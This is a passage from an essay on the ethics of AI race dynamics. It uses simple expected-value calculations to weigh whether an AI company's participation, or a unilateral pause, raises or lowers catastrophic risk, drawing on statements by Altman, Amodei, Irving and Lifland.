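Altman gave this reason before OpenAI existed. In a May 2015 email to Musk, which became public through their lawsuit, he wrote that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. He thought that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Amodei applies the argument to countries, writing that not building AI either deprives people of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers", and that authoritarian countries would keep going even if every company in the democracies stopped. Anthropic therefore wants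 the democracies to have a commanding lead by 2028.

For a person who believes this, the decision no longer needs unusual values. Suppose an executive thinks the chance of catastrophe is 25 percent without her company and 23 percent with it. If S is again the value of success and C the value of catastrophe, taking part improves the expected outcome by

$$(0.77S+0.23C)-(0.75S+0.25C)=0.02\,(S-C)$$

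This is positive for anyone who prefers success to catastrophe. How much success would improve on the present doesn't matter, because she can't keep the present as it is. She could expect no worthwhile benefits from AI and still build it, since lowering the risk by two points would save an expected 164 million of the 8.2 billion people now alive. An outsider who saw only her 23 percent risk estimate might still conclude that she was gambling with everyone's lives for money.

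Her argument depends on the two-point reduction in risk, which nobody can measure. Her company may be more careful than its rivals and still speed up the race. Amodei acknowledges that being ahead "also accelerates the field". If her company's caution lowers the risk by two points but the extra competition raises it by three, the total rises from 25 to 26 percent, and by the same ordinary values she should close the company.

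She might also be wrong about what others would do if she stopped. Anthropic has argued that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider deliberation that is needed, according to a passage quoted in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026), a commentary on Amodei's essay. But even a small chance that others would follow makes a large difference. Suppose that a general pause would bring the risk down to 5 percent. If closing her company had a 10 percent chance of leading to one, the risk without her would be

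$$0.9\times 25\%+0.1\times 5\%=23\%$$

and her reason for building would be gone.

She could also test whether others would follow without closing the company. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026), the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving defends a pause in which a company stops improving its models, moves its staff to safety research and products, and resumes if nobody else stops. Suppose a failed attempt would shrink the company's lead and raise the risk from 23 to 23.5 percent. Trying would then lower the expected risk if the chance that others would follow were above about 3 percent. Lifland proposes something similar between countries. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States is serious, negotiate, and resume only if the talks failed.

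A defender of Anthropic's position could put the chance that others, especially in China, would follow a pause at 1 percent, or think that a failed pause would do much more damage. These are disagreements about facts. An executive who relies on either claim should be able to say roughly how likely a pause is to spread and what evidence would change her mind.

The industry's history is a further reason for doubt. Altman and Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015 partly because they distrusted Google. Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021, saying they wanted to put safety first. Musk founded xAI in 2023 as an alternative to both OpenAI and Google. Each new company added a competitor to the race its founders had worried about. If the other companies would take over the work of any company that shut down, a company's presence lowers the risk only if it is more careful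 than the others are on average, which can't be true of all of them.

Amodei answers that a careful company also improves its rivals. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of some safety practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few recruits do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, several companies could each lower the total risk, even though they compete. So far the main evidence is his own account. To check it, outsiders would need to see whether rivals adopted the costly practices as well as the ones that help with hiring.
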